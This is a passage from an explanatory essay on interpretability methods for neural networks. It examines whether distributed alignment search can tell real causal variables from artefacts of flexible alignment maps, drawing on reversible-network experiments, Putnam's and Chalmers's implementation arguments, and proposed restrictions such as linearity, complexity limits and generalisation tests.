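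The theorem also covers only swaps between real inputs. DAS has the same limit, so the theorem applies to the method as researchers practise it. A stricter test could set a variable's coordinate to a value that no input produces. For v in the conjunction network this makes little sense, because the algorithm has no prediction for a value of 0.5. For a numerical variable such as a running total, the test could refute a map that works only for the values in the data. But within a single layer, someone could then build another map that covers the new values too, since even a small region of hidden states contains as many points as a whole line.

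### Reversible networks on the equality task

The theorem shows that a map exists but not that gradient descent can find it. To see what a search finds in practice, Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with three kinds of map. The simplest leaves the neurons as they are and selects groups of them. The second is a rotation, as in standard DAS. The third is a reversible network, which splits the coordinates into two halves. A small neural network takes one half as input and computes amounts to add to the other, and then the halves swap roles. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order recovers the original coordinates, so the map is invertible however complicated the small networks are.

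The trained network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and solved the task almost perfectly. Selecting groups of neurons generally gave the worst alignments. With rotations, IIA for the equality variables fell substantially in the third layer, much as in the original experiments with DAS. The usual interpretation is that the network has finished using "x1 = x2" by then. But with reversible networks, IIA was close to 100% in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variable depended on the map.

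Reversible networks also found alignments in untrained networks. With the most complex maps, the algorithm with both equality variables scored over 80% in the first layer of an untrained network. In the original experiments, rotations had stayed at chance in untrained networks of this size. As training went on, simpler maps reached higher scores.

No kind of map located the identity of the first object. IIA stayed near 50%, which is chance, even with reversible networks. These networks were too small to fit the full training set. Their IIA on the training swaps was over 99% when there were 1,000 swaps, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. The failure therefore neither contradicts the theorem nor shows that the layer did not encode the object's identity.

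This complicates the earlier argument that DAS discovers roles because its search can fail. A failed search is evidence about the network only if we know why it failed. If the map is a rotation, failure shows at most that no rotation works, and if it is a reversible network, we also need to know whether a larger reversible network would have succeeded.

### A known algorithm and its rival

In these experiments, nobody knew for certain which algorithm the network used. Sutter and colleagues removed this uncertainty in another task by choosing an algorithm and training networks to use it. The input consists of six objects, x1 to x6, and the answer is true if x3 = x4 and at least one of the pairs (x1, x2) and (x5, x6) also matches. Two algorithms can solve this task.

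- And-Or-And has one variable for "x1 = x2 and x3 = x4" and another for "x3 = x4 and x5 = x6". The answer is true if either variable is true.
- And-Or has one variable for "x3 = x4" and another for "x1 = x2 or x5 = x6". The answer is true if both variables are true.

Each algorithm requires a layer to hold different information. If x3 and x4 differ, both variables of And-Or-And are false whatever the other objects are. A layer that held only those two values would not have enough information to compute "x1 = x2 or x5 = x6", so And-Or would fail there.

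The researchers trained one network so that swaps between fixed groups of neurons in its second layer matched And-Or-And, and trained another in the same way to match And-Or. Then they froze both networks and searched each one for both algorithms. They chose the test swaps so that half should change the output, so swaps that had no effect would score 50%. The table gives approximate IIA in the second layer.

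| Algorithm built into the network | That algorithm, with a rotation | Its rival, with a rotation | Both algorithms, with a reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | 100% | 75% | Almost no difference between them |
| And-Or | 100% | 65% | 100% |

The reversible networks did not distinguish the built-in algorithm from its rival. They fit the rival too, presumably because the layer still contained some information about the other objects, as the second assumption requires.

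Rotations gave the right answer in both networks, which is good evidence that restricting the map can restore a real test. But these networks were easy cases, because the researchers had trained the variables into separate groups of neurons. A rotation can always find such groups, since it can leave the axes where they are. The variables may be harder to find in a network that develops its own way of storing them.

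### Language models with and without the skill

Sutter and colleagues also studied the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. They searched Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters for a variable that represents whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Each swap replaced half the coordinates of a hidden state in the middle layer.

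Only the two larger models learned the task. Reversible networks nevertheless found alignments in models of all four sizes. The alignment was perfect in untrained models of every size, although for the 410-million-parameter model this held only when the test used names from the training set. For the two smaller models, IIA was higher before training than after.

That last result makes more sense if IIA under a flexible map measures how easily the map can extract the information in the input than if it measures how far the model implements the algorithm. Random weights scramble this information but preserve it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the small models' hidden states become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder to extract.

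For the untrained model with 31 million parameters, the search's loss hardly moved between 4,000 and 6,000 steps, then fell suddenly. Someone who had stopped at 5,000 steps might have concluded that the model contained no such variable. In one of five further training runs of the largest model, the search found no good alignment even though the model had learned the task. The researchers suspect that they had not trained the map well enough.

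They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through its training. It began to learn the task around step 3,000. A reversible network with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before the model had learned anything. Reversible networks with one or two layers reached perfect IIA later in training. Rotations approached 100% only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly along with the model's accuracy.

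The result for rotations is some evidence that the trained model stores this variable linearly. If the model had learned to store the variable in another form, its accuracy would have risen while the rotation's score stayed low. Sutter and colleagues lean toward this conclusion but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can help solve the task.

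These results lead to the dilemma in the paper's title. Investigators who allow only rotations may miss variables that a network stores in another form, but if they allow any map, every algorithm that matches the network's behavior will pass. Geiger and colleagues mention an example of nonlinear storage in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. These networks learned to repeat lists of symbols and stored them in a clearly nonlinear "onion" form. But in August 2025 they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly.

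### High scores without the right answers

The experiments on models that cannot do the task go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves it. The conjunction network shows how a network can score well even when it doesn't solve the task. If we raise its threshold from 1.8 to 3, it no longer computes conjunction, because no input gives a sum above 1.88 and the network outputs "false" for every input.

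We can still align it with "x1 and not v" by using the construction from the proof, in which each coordinate identifies the whole input. A swap between two different inputs then always gives a new combination, even if v has the same value in both. The map can send this combination to a hidden state with the predicted output, such as (2, 2) for "true". The twelve pairs with two different inputs therefore all give the right result. In the other four pairs, the base and the source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing, and only (1, 1) gives the wrong result. The network has an IIA of 94% (15 of 16 pairs), although it never outputs "true" without a swap.

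The score can be even more misleading when there are more inputs. With a thousand inputs, only one pair in a thousand uses the same input as base and source, so a network that gave the wrong answer to every input could still have an IIA of 99.9%.

IIA can thus be nearly perfect even when causal abstraction fails, as in the experiments on untrained models. Checking the network's ordinary answers exposes the error, as with gender and verb number. But this check doesn't address the theorem, because the theorem concerns networks that do solve the task.

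### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers have debated a similar result about physical systems since the 1980s. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs the argument and replies to it.

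Putnam assumes that a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because it is always exposed to changing radiation and gravity from outside. We can label the rock's states in the seven successive minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 as s1 to s7. Suppose the automaton alternates between two states, A and B. We can define the rock's state a as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and its state b as "s2, s4 or s6". The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton's sequence. The same method works for any other automaton that takes no input.

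Putnam's assumption that states never repeat, like the assumption that no two inputs share a hidden state, ensures that there are enough distinct states to group in any way one likes. A natural objection to Putnam is that a and b are artificial groupings. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. A criterion for gerrymandered parts would have to supply that distinction.

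Chalmers replies that an implementation has to support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened under other conditions. The rock would have to move from state a to state b however it had reached state a, even if its surroundings had been slightly different. It would also need states corresponding to the parts of the automaton that this run never reached. Putnam's grouping guarantees neither, because it matches only a single run.

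Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a particular program on a particular input. Even if he is right, a trace would not be enough for interpretability, because an investigator who proposes an algorithm for a network wants to know what the network would do if a variable had a different value.

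#### Why counterfactuals are not enough

Chalmers's reply does not extend to the theorem about networks, because interchange interventions are tests of counterfactuals, and the maps in the proof pass all of them. When v changes in the conjunction network, the output changes as the algorithm predicts for every base and source.

Chalmers himself shows that a system can easily satisfy the counterfactuals. Suppose it contains a clock, which reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays in whatever state someone sets. Each dial setting provides a different sequence of states, and one can assign these sequences to the parts of the automaton that the actual run never reached. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input.

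For automata that take inputs, he replaces the clock with an input memory, a component that enters a different state for every sequence of inputs. A system with an input memory, a dial and the right outputs implements every automaton with those outputs. His example is a machine that always outputs zero. With a dial and an input memory, it also implements a machine that checks whether each input is prime and then outputs zero either way.

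This result is a close precursor of the theorem. A network in which no two inputs share a hidden state has an input memory at every layer, and a network that solves the task produces the right outputs. Under both the result and the theorem, saying that a system implements a particular computation adds very little to a description of its behaviour.

#### Components in separate regions

Chalmers concludes that simple automata lack the structure that computation needs. He proposes combinatorial-state automata, whose states consist of several components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the system must behave correctly when the components take new combinations of values. Interchange interventions also require correct behavior under new combinations when they combine one component from the source with the rest from the base.

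An ordinary input memory fails this test, because each component's next state must depend on the other components too. A system could still pass trivially if every component kept a complete record of all the components. With three components, the records would triple in length at every step, and after a hundred steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. Chalmers concludes that no physically realistic system could implement an automaton this way.

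The proof about networks uses the same trick, since each coordinate identifies the whole hidden state, but the explosion doesn't occur. A single real number can hold any amount of information, and even with rounded numbers a wide layer can hold far more than the inputs require. A network also has a fixed number of layers, and the record doesn't have to grow with each one. The construction is possible because the map determines the hidden state after each swap, whereas Chalmers's cheating system has to produce its own next state.

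Requiring components to occupy separate regions would block the construction, but DAS is deliberately designed to work without that requirement. Chalmers warns that if an arbitrary mapping of the whole system fixes the value of each component, we can no longer say that the system works through interaction between independent parts. A reversible network is such a mapping, since each of its coordinates can depend on every neuron. However, the requirement allows groups of neurons but excludes the lines at 20° and 110° in the conjunction network, even though those directions carry the network's inputs. Chalmers allows that a weaker kind of independence might be enough, since computers with virtual memory, for instance, can keep the same variable in different places at different times.

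He also suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism to underlie each transition of the automaton, a condition that doesn't mention regions. The false implementations rely on a separate arrangement for each case. He leaves the details open, but such a condition could exclude the eight-cell map for the conjunction network. In that network, changing x1 from 0 to 1 moves the hidden state by (0.94, 0.34) whatever x2 is. Under the eight-cell map, changing v from 1 to 0 moves it by (1.06, 1.66) if the base is (1, 0), and by (−1.66, −2.94), almost the opposite direction, if the base is (0, 1).

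## Which restrictions on the map can be justified

An investigator can exclude the eight-cell map by restricting which maps count, but the restriction needs a justification beyond excluding that map. A restriction can also fail by allowing maps that impose a variable on the network, or by excluding the map that shows where the network really holds one.

### A defence that accepts the theorem

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. On their definition, a network implements every algorithm you can get by translating the network's states into new variables, as an alignment map does, and then grouping and merging those variables. Which algorithms a network implements therefore depends on which translations are allowed.

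One of their examples is the pair of algorithms for hierarchical equality that raised the problem of grue. The natural algorithm has the variables P ("x1 = x2") and Q ("x3 = x4"), and the rival has P and R (the answer). A translation turns the rival into the natural algorithm, but the interventions become more complicated. Setting P to false in the natural algorithm leaves Q unchanged, so the output is true exactly when x3 and x4 differ. To get the same result in the rival, an experimenter has to hold P at false and replace the rule for R with one that ignores x1 and x2.

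Geiger and colleagues point out that these compound interventions still combine like ordinary ones. For example, setting P and then Q gives the same result as setting Q and then P. An experimenter who knows the map can therefore control each variable separately and predict the network's output. If explanation requires only answers about what would happen under interventions, nothing is wrong with such a map. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the theorem's proof can be read as a recipe for controlling a network.

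Geiger and colleagues do not think, however, that every implemented algorithm explains much. Researchers observe only a sample of a system's behaviour, they want to know what it will do after further training, and the tasks they care about seldom have exact limits. Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the natural algorithm describes her competence, she should also succeed with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. An algorithm that fits her only through an arbitrary map does not support this prediction, because nothing ensures that the map will assign the arrows the right values. Geiger and colleagues expect variables "native to how the system works" to give better predictions. They think the right restriction may differ between brains and networks, and from task to task.

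This moves the problem from implementation to explanation without solving it, because "native" needs a criterion as much as "proper part" did in Franklin-Hall's objection. Geiger and colleagues also overstate how hard the theorem's maps are to find when they say that reversible networks could not learn them. Those networks failed for the identity of the first object, but they reached nearly 100% in every layer for the equality variables.

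Their discussion of representation gives another reason to restrict maps. Following Harding (2023), they require that a representation carry information about something, that the system use this information, and that the representation be capable of error. Suppose a network registers a few unequal pairs as equal and gives wrong verdicts on them. A flexible map can align the network perfectly with a variable that means "equal, or one of those few pairs". Relative to that variable, the network never misrepresents anything. To say that it misrepresents some pairs as equal, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits the network less well, so the map with the highest IIA may give the worse explanation.

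Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and reject the search for one true decomposition of a network. They note that sparse autoencoders find more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's settings, which is a problem only if there is a single right set of features. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. These standards can conflict. The eight-cell map for the conjunction network supports intervention perfectly on the four inputs, but it does not predict what happens on any other input. Prediction therefore has to be the main standard for excluding bad maps.

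### Why linear subspaces are cheap to read

The usual restriction is to linear maps, and the best argument for it is that each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values before it applies a nonlinear step. If a variable lies along a direction, any neuron in the next layer can recover its value with a suitable choice of weights. A variable such as "x1 and x2 differ" takes more neurons to compute when a layer holds x1 and x2 separately. The next layer needs one neuron for the amount by which x1 exceeds x2 and another for the amount by which x2 exceeds x1, and a later neuron has to add the two.

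Geiger and colleagues note that neuroscientists often reason in the same way. They infer that if a linear regression can decode something from one brain region, another region can probably read it. But some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, and others consider them too restrictive.

The argument that nonlinearity requires extra neurons supports linearity as a default but not as a rule, because two extra neurons are a small addition and a deep network has many layers. Sutter and colleagues add that networks compute nonlinear functions, so we have no prior reason to expect everything in them to be linear.

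Linearity also partly meets Chalmers's requirement of a uniform causal mechanism. In a linear swap, the change in the hidden state depends only on the difference between base and source within the subspace. If each value of a variable has its own fixed coordinate, changing the variable moves the hidden state by the same vector whatever the other variables are. The eight-cell map lacked this property. But uniformity does not guarantee a correct boundary, because swaps along the line at 14° are just as uniform as swaps along the line at 20°, and linear maps can also pick out parasite features.

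A stricter version of the restriction limits how far a map may stretch the hidden state. Sun and Toneva's definition of a representation allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. Applied to alignment, this limit would stop a map from amplifying tiny differences that don't affect later layers. It would also exclude the parasite feature in the earlier numerical example, which had to amplify a difference by a factor of at least 1.75. Rotations satisfy the limit because they preserve lengths.

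### Encodings that linear maps miss

The linear representation hypothesis combines the claim that a variable occupies a linear subspace with the stronger claim that its values lie along a single straight line. The two claims need different evidence, and most of the evidence against linearity counts only against the stronger one.

Engels and colleagues (2025), for example, found features in pretrained language models that need more than one dimension, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so DAS can find that plane if the experimenter sets k to at least 2. A search with k fixed at 1 can return only one coordinate of the circle, such as the horizontal one.

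*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) shows how moving a hidden state in a straight line can fail inside such a subspace. It studies language models whose predictions form a normal distribution over numbers. The hidden states for different means lie on a curve. The researchers tried to raise the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Moving a hidden state in a straight line brought the mean to 500 but made the distribution too wide, while moving it along the curve kept the distribution's shape.

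Feucht and colleagues (2026) report the same contrast for several tasks, including reasoning about cycles and sequences, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They fit one curved surface to the hidden states and another to the output probabilities. Moving the hidden state along the first surface produces outputs that follow the second, whereas moving it in a straight line produces unnatural outputs. Similarly, a straight line from one o'clock to seven o'clock on a clock face passes through the centre, which doesn't correspond to any hour.

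These results are a reason to be cautious about steering, which moves a hidden state through intermediate positions. An interchange intervention that swaps the whole plane of the clock copies a position from a real input, so it never puts the state between hours. Curvature is therefore an objection to treating a single line in the plane as a part, but not to treating the whole plane as one.

The "onion" encoding that Csordás and colleagues (2024) found in small recurrent networks is a more serious counterexample. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes a symbol, and its size encodes the symbol's position in the list. A version with two symbols, a and b, shows why linear maps fail here. The symbol in the first position adds 1 to its own coordinate, and the symbol in the second position adds 0.1.

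| List | Coordinates for a and b | First coordinate minus second |
|---|---|---|
| a, a | (1.1, 0) | 1.1 |
| a, b | (1, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| b, a | (0.1, 1) | −0.9 |
| b, b | (0, 1.1) | −1.1 |

The four hidden states all lie on one line. The sign of the number in the last column gives the first symbol. If we remove the first symbol's contribution, which is 1 or −1, the sign of what remains gives the second. Suppose we want to copy only the first symbol from the list "b, a" into the list "a, b". The result should be "b, b", but a swap along the line gives "b, a", because it carries over the second symbol too. No rotation can give the two symbols separate coordinates, since the states differ along only one line. A nonlinear map can, and a network could plausibly read the list in a matching way, by outputting the first symbol, subtracting its contribution and reading the next. A limit on stretching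 would wrongly exclude this map, because the second symbol's contribution is only a tenth the size of the first's.

An encoding may also look nonlinear because the investigator chose a poor variable. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on moves in the board game Othello and concluded that it represents the board nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then found a linear representation of whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. Each description follows from the other once you know whose turn it is, just as "green" and "grue" can each be defined in terms of the other. An investigator who responded to the first result by allowing nonlinear maps would have found a variable that the network may never compute.

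So requiring the map to be linear wrongly excludes some encodings, but it is unclear how often this happens in large language models. The lack of known examples in pretrained models is only weak evidence for linearity, because most researchers have searched only with linear maps.

### Limits on complexity

If linear maps are too restrictive, an investigator could allow nonlinear ones but penalise complexity. Researchers argued about such penalties when their main tool was the probe, a classifier trained to predict some property of the input from hidden states. A powerful probe may succeed because it has memorised the answers or learned to compute them.

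Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect when a probe learns a task itself instead of extracting the answer from the network's hidden states. They gave each word an arbitrary label, trained the same kind of probe to predict it, and subtracted the probe's accuracy on these labels from its accuracy on the real property. If a probe does equally well on both, its success is weak evidence about the network. Voita and Titov (2020) used minimum description length, which counts the bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A complicated probe adds to the count, and so does each error. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) reported how accuracy rises with probe complexity instead of choosing one level of complexity.

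According to Sutter and colleagues, the field never resolved this dispute. Interventions seemed to avoid it because they change what the network does instead of only predicting a label. But an alignment map, like a probe, can supply a computation that the network lacks. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts applied control tasks to DAS in *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of interpretability methods on linguistic tasks. As in the original DAS experiments, methods of this kind sometimes scored above chance on networks with random weights, so a raw score needs a control.

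In the conjunction network, there were sixteen ways to fill the four empty cells in the table for v, which is 1 if the inputs differ. Each gives an algorithm that computes conjunction, but most are absurd. Using all sixteen as control tasks gives the following scores.

| Target | Best line | Unrestricted map |
|---|---|---|
| First input, x1 | 100% | 100% |
| "x1 and not v" | 88% | 100% |
| Average of the sixteen algorithms with v | 80% | 100% |

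With an unrestricted map, the real variable has no advantage over the controls. With lines it has an advantage of 20 points, so success with lines is some evidence that a variable is real. A score of 88% is only 8 points above the average control. One of the sixteen algorithms scores 100% even with a line, because v never affects its output and any direction that the final step ignores will pass. Controls therefore have to require a change in the output often enough that such a direction would fail.

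In the addition experiment, the maps that made the carry add amounts other than 10 were a control of this kind. But even a large margin over controls would not prove that a subspace is a part, because the line at 14° has the same margin as the line at 20°.

A limit on the map's description length excludes the construction in the theorem's proof. For a network with 1,000 inputs, that map has to specify an output for each of the 999,000 ordered pairs of different inputs, whereas a direction in a 768-dimensional hidden state takes 767 numbers to specify, however many inputs there are. But the limit does not exclude every variable that the map itself creates. The map with coordinates x1 and v has a very short description, so a limit that allowed the onion map would probably allow it too.

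The length of a description also depends on the language. In a language that has a word for "differ" but none for "x2", x1 and v can be described as briefly as x1 and x2 can in ours. Goodman's grue problem therefore arises again for simplicity. Kalewold's objection to preferring the account with the fewest parts was similar. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat explanations as compressions but admit that compression is not enough, because a zip file compresses data without helping anyone understand it.

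No threshold for complexity seems principled. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained, simpler and simpler maps could align the sentence-completion variable, but the scores do not show how many layers a map can have before it builds the variable instead of finding it. An investigator can avoid choosing a number by comparing the complexity needed before and after training. Training clearly made the variable easier to extract in this model, which is evidence that training organised the information, but the network might still not use it.

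### New inputs

Requiring a map to work on inputs outside its training set corresponds to Craver's stability condition. This requirement also follows from Geiger and colleagues' view that good explanations predict new behaviour. The theorem does not guarantee that its maps meet it.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on the same Pythia model. Their main experiment used the same names in the training and test data, but no sentence appeared in both. In a further experiment, they used different names for testing.

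| Network and map | Familiar names, new sentences | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reversible network | Perfect or nearly so | No alignment found |
| Fully trained, reversible network | Perfect or nearly so | Perfect |
| Fully trained, rotation | Close to perfect | Reasonably high |

The paper's main text says that maps fail to generalise when the names are new, but its appendix shows that this was true only for the untrained network. This makes the test much more useful, because new names separated the network that had learned the task from the one that had not, even with a flexible map. Testing only on new sentences would not have revealed this difference. The authors acknowledge that their maps did generalise to held-out data of the same kind, and say it would be interesting to know why.

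The results for hierarchical equality suggest part of the answer. Each object in that task is a random list of four numbers, so almost every object in the test data is new. Reversible networks used as maps still scored over 80% on an untrained network. The same rule determines whether any two lists are equal, so a map that learns it can apply it to new objects without help from the network. With names, the relation between two tokens and their random vectors gives a map less to generalise from.

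Requiring a map to generalise therefore rules out maps that memorise, but not maps that compute the answer themselves. In the And-Or experiments, the rival algorithm passed when the maps were reversible networks, even though the network being studied had been built to use the other algorithm. A better test would check whether the map succeeds and fails where the network does. A map that keeps working on inputs the network handles wrongly, or in a network that has learned nothing, is probably computing the answer itself.

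The requirement can also exclude real parts. A network may have learned a rule for common names only, or may handle dollars and Turkish lira through separate subspaces. In the second case, a subspace that worked only for dollars would be a real part with a narrow role. How far a map must generalise depends on what the investigator claims about the variable. A subspace for "the price in dollars is above the lower bound" only has to work for dollars, but if the claim is about prices in any currency, the subspace has to work in every currency the network can handle.

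### Variables that the network reads

A more direct restriction requires the variable to play a role in the network's own computation. Ordinary inputs should move the hidden state along it, and later layers should respond to that movement. This restriction combines Craver's plausibility condition with the input and output sides of a functional role, and it excludes the parasite features that requiring linearity alone would allow.

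Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a related standard, explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer, and not only its outputs, match the network's. Unlike Williams and colleagues, they argue that a network has a unique ideal explanation to match. But an algorithm's intermediate value may be "true", while the network's activation is a list of numbers, so we need a map to compare them. An unrestricted map can make any algorithm match the network, so explanatory faithfulness cannot replace a restriction on the map because it depends on one.

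The requirement of use has a similar problem. In the map for the conjunction network with coordinates x1 and v, ordinary inputs change v. Swapping v always gives a hidden state that some input produces, and the output changes as predicted. By these tests, the network uses v.

The problem with v seems to be that the final step, which adds 1.28·x1 and 0.60·x2, doesn't respond to it consistently. If x1 is 0, changing v from 0 to 1 changes x2 from 0 to 1 and raises the sum by 0.60. If x1 is 1, the same change in v changes x2 from 1 to 0 and lowers the sum by 0.60. By contrast, changing x2 from 0 to 1 always raises the sum by 0.60. We could therefore require that at least one neuron in the next layer respond to the variable consistently, whatever the other variables are.

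This requirement should apply to the next layer rather than the output. The effect of "x1 = x2" on the final verdict also reverses depending on "x3 = x4", even though "x1 = x2" is a good variable. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues set by hand, two neurons hold the amounts by which x1 exceeds x2 and x2 exceeds x1. Their sum is zero when x1 and x2 match. Three of the four neurons in the next layer take this sum as input, each with a fixed weight. The reversal arises later, when the network combines their results.

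The requirement that a network read variables consistently justifies linear maps better than convenience does. If a given change in a variable always moves the hidden state by the same vector, it also changes a neuron's weighted sum by a fixed amount. The restriction to linear maps therefore follows fairly naturally for variables that the next layer reads in one step, but not for variables that the network extracts over several steps, as it might with an onion representation. To recognise those, an investigator has to examine the later layers together, which is hard in a large model.

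The requirement can also miss real parts. A backup route may carry a variable that later layers read only when the main route fails, and a safety check may depend on a direction that ordinary inputs almost never activate. As with generalisation, the investigator has to specify the inputs on which the variable is supposed to matter. Even then, consistent reading does not distinguish 14° from 20°, because the final step gives each coordinate a fixed weight.

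### When blocks keep their causal meaning

The remaining restriction is on how a map may mix coordinates. Identifiability theory is the study of when data determine the quantities that produced them. Some of its results show only that the data determine blocks of coordinates, not the axes inside each block. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask whether knowing the blocks is enough for interventions.

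They start with a network's learned coordinates divided into blocks, and an algorithm in which each variable depends on exactly one block. Interventions replace whole blocks. They then change the coordinates and ask when two things remain true: each variable still depends on one group of coordinates, and setting the variable still means setting that group to fixed values. Their theorem says that a change of coordinates preserves every such algorithm exactly when it consists of two steps:

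1. an invertible change within each block, which may be nonlinear;
2. a reordering of the coordinates, with a record of where each block's coordinates have gone.

A change that mixes blocks breaks the correspondence for at least one algorithm. Their example replaces x1 with "x1 and x2 differ" and keeps x2. When x1 is 0, the two inputs differ exactly when x2 is 1, so setting x1 to 0 now means copying the value of x2 into the new first coordinate instead of setting a coordinate to a fixed value. The original x1 also now depends on both new coordinates.

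Mixing the blocks does not break every algorithm. Suppose there are four inputs, each 0 or 1, with x1 and x2 in one block and x3 and x4 in the other, and an algorithm uses only whether the two inputs in each block differ. Flipping both x1 and x2 whenever x3 is 1 mixes the blocks but does not change whether x1 and x2 differ, so the algorithm still works. An algorithm that used x1 itself would break.

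The theorem shows why the horizontal slice of the clock face is not a stable unit of intervention. A rotation within the plane changes the horizontal coordinate but leaves the plane intact, so the stable unit is the whole plane. The theorem also allows nonlinear changes inside a block, which suggests that linearity matters more for separating variables than for describing the values of one variable. Finally, it gives a way to compare two successful searches. If the map from one set of learned coordinates to the other mixes their blocks, the searches have found different blocks, even if both have an IIA of 100%.

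Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the result with autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it. They trained one reference autoencoder and ten others on synthetic data with two concepts, and kept the reference and the four others that reconstructed the data well enough. When they translated an edit to one block of the reference into the matching block of each of the four, it had nearly the intended effect, with a normalised error of at most 0.012. Their errors in reconstructing unedited data were about 0.008. This is a favourable case, because the autoencoders' structure matched the process that generated the data and the researchers used known concept values to label the blocks.

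The theorem assumes the blocks, the algorithm and an exact correspondence between them, which are what an investigator using DAS most wants to find out. It also assumes that both models are deterministic. If we begin with x1 and v as the blocks, the theorem protects that division as well as it protects the division into x1 and x2. Each division looks like an illegitimate mixture when described in terms of the other, as "green" and "grue" do.

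Other identifiability results are about deriving the blocks from the data. Independent subspace analysis looks for subspaces whose contents vary independently. In the conjunction network, if the four inputs are equally common, the coordinates at 20° and 110° are independent, and no other pair of perpendicular lines has this property. Independence therefore picks out 20° over 14° without an algorithm or any swaps, which IIA could not do. But x1 and v are also independent on these inputs, so the method needs the restriction to linear maps to exclude v. It also needs the inputs to be independent, and in ordinary text the quantities that a language model tracks, such as a city's country and its language, usually are not.
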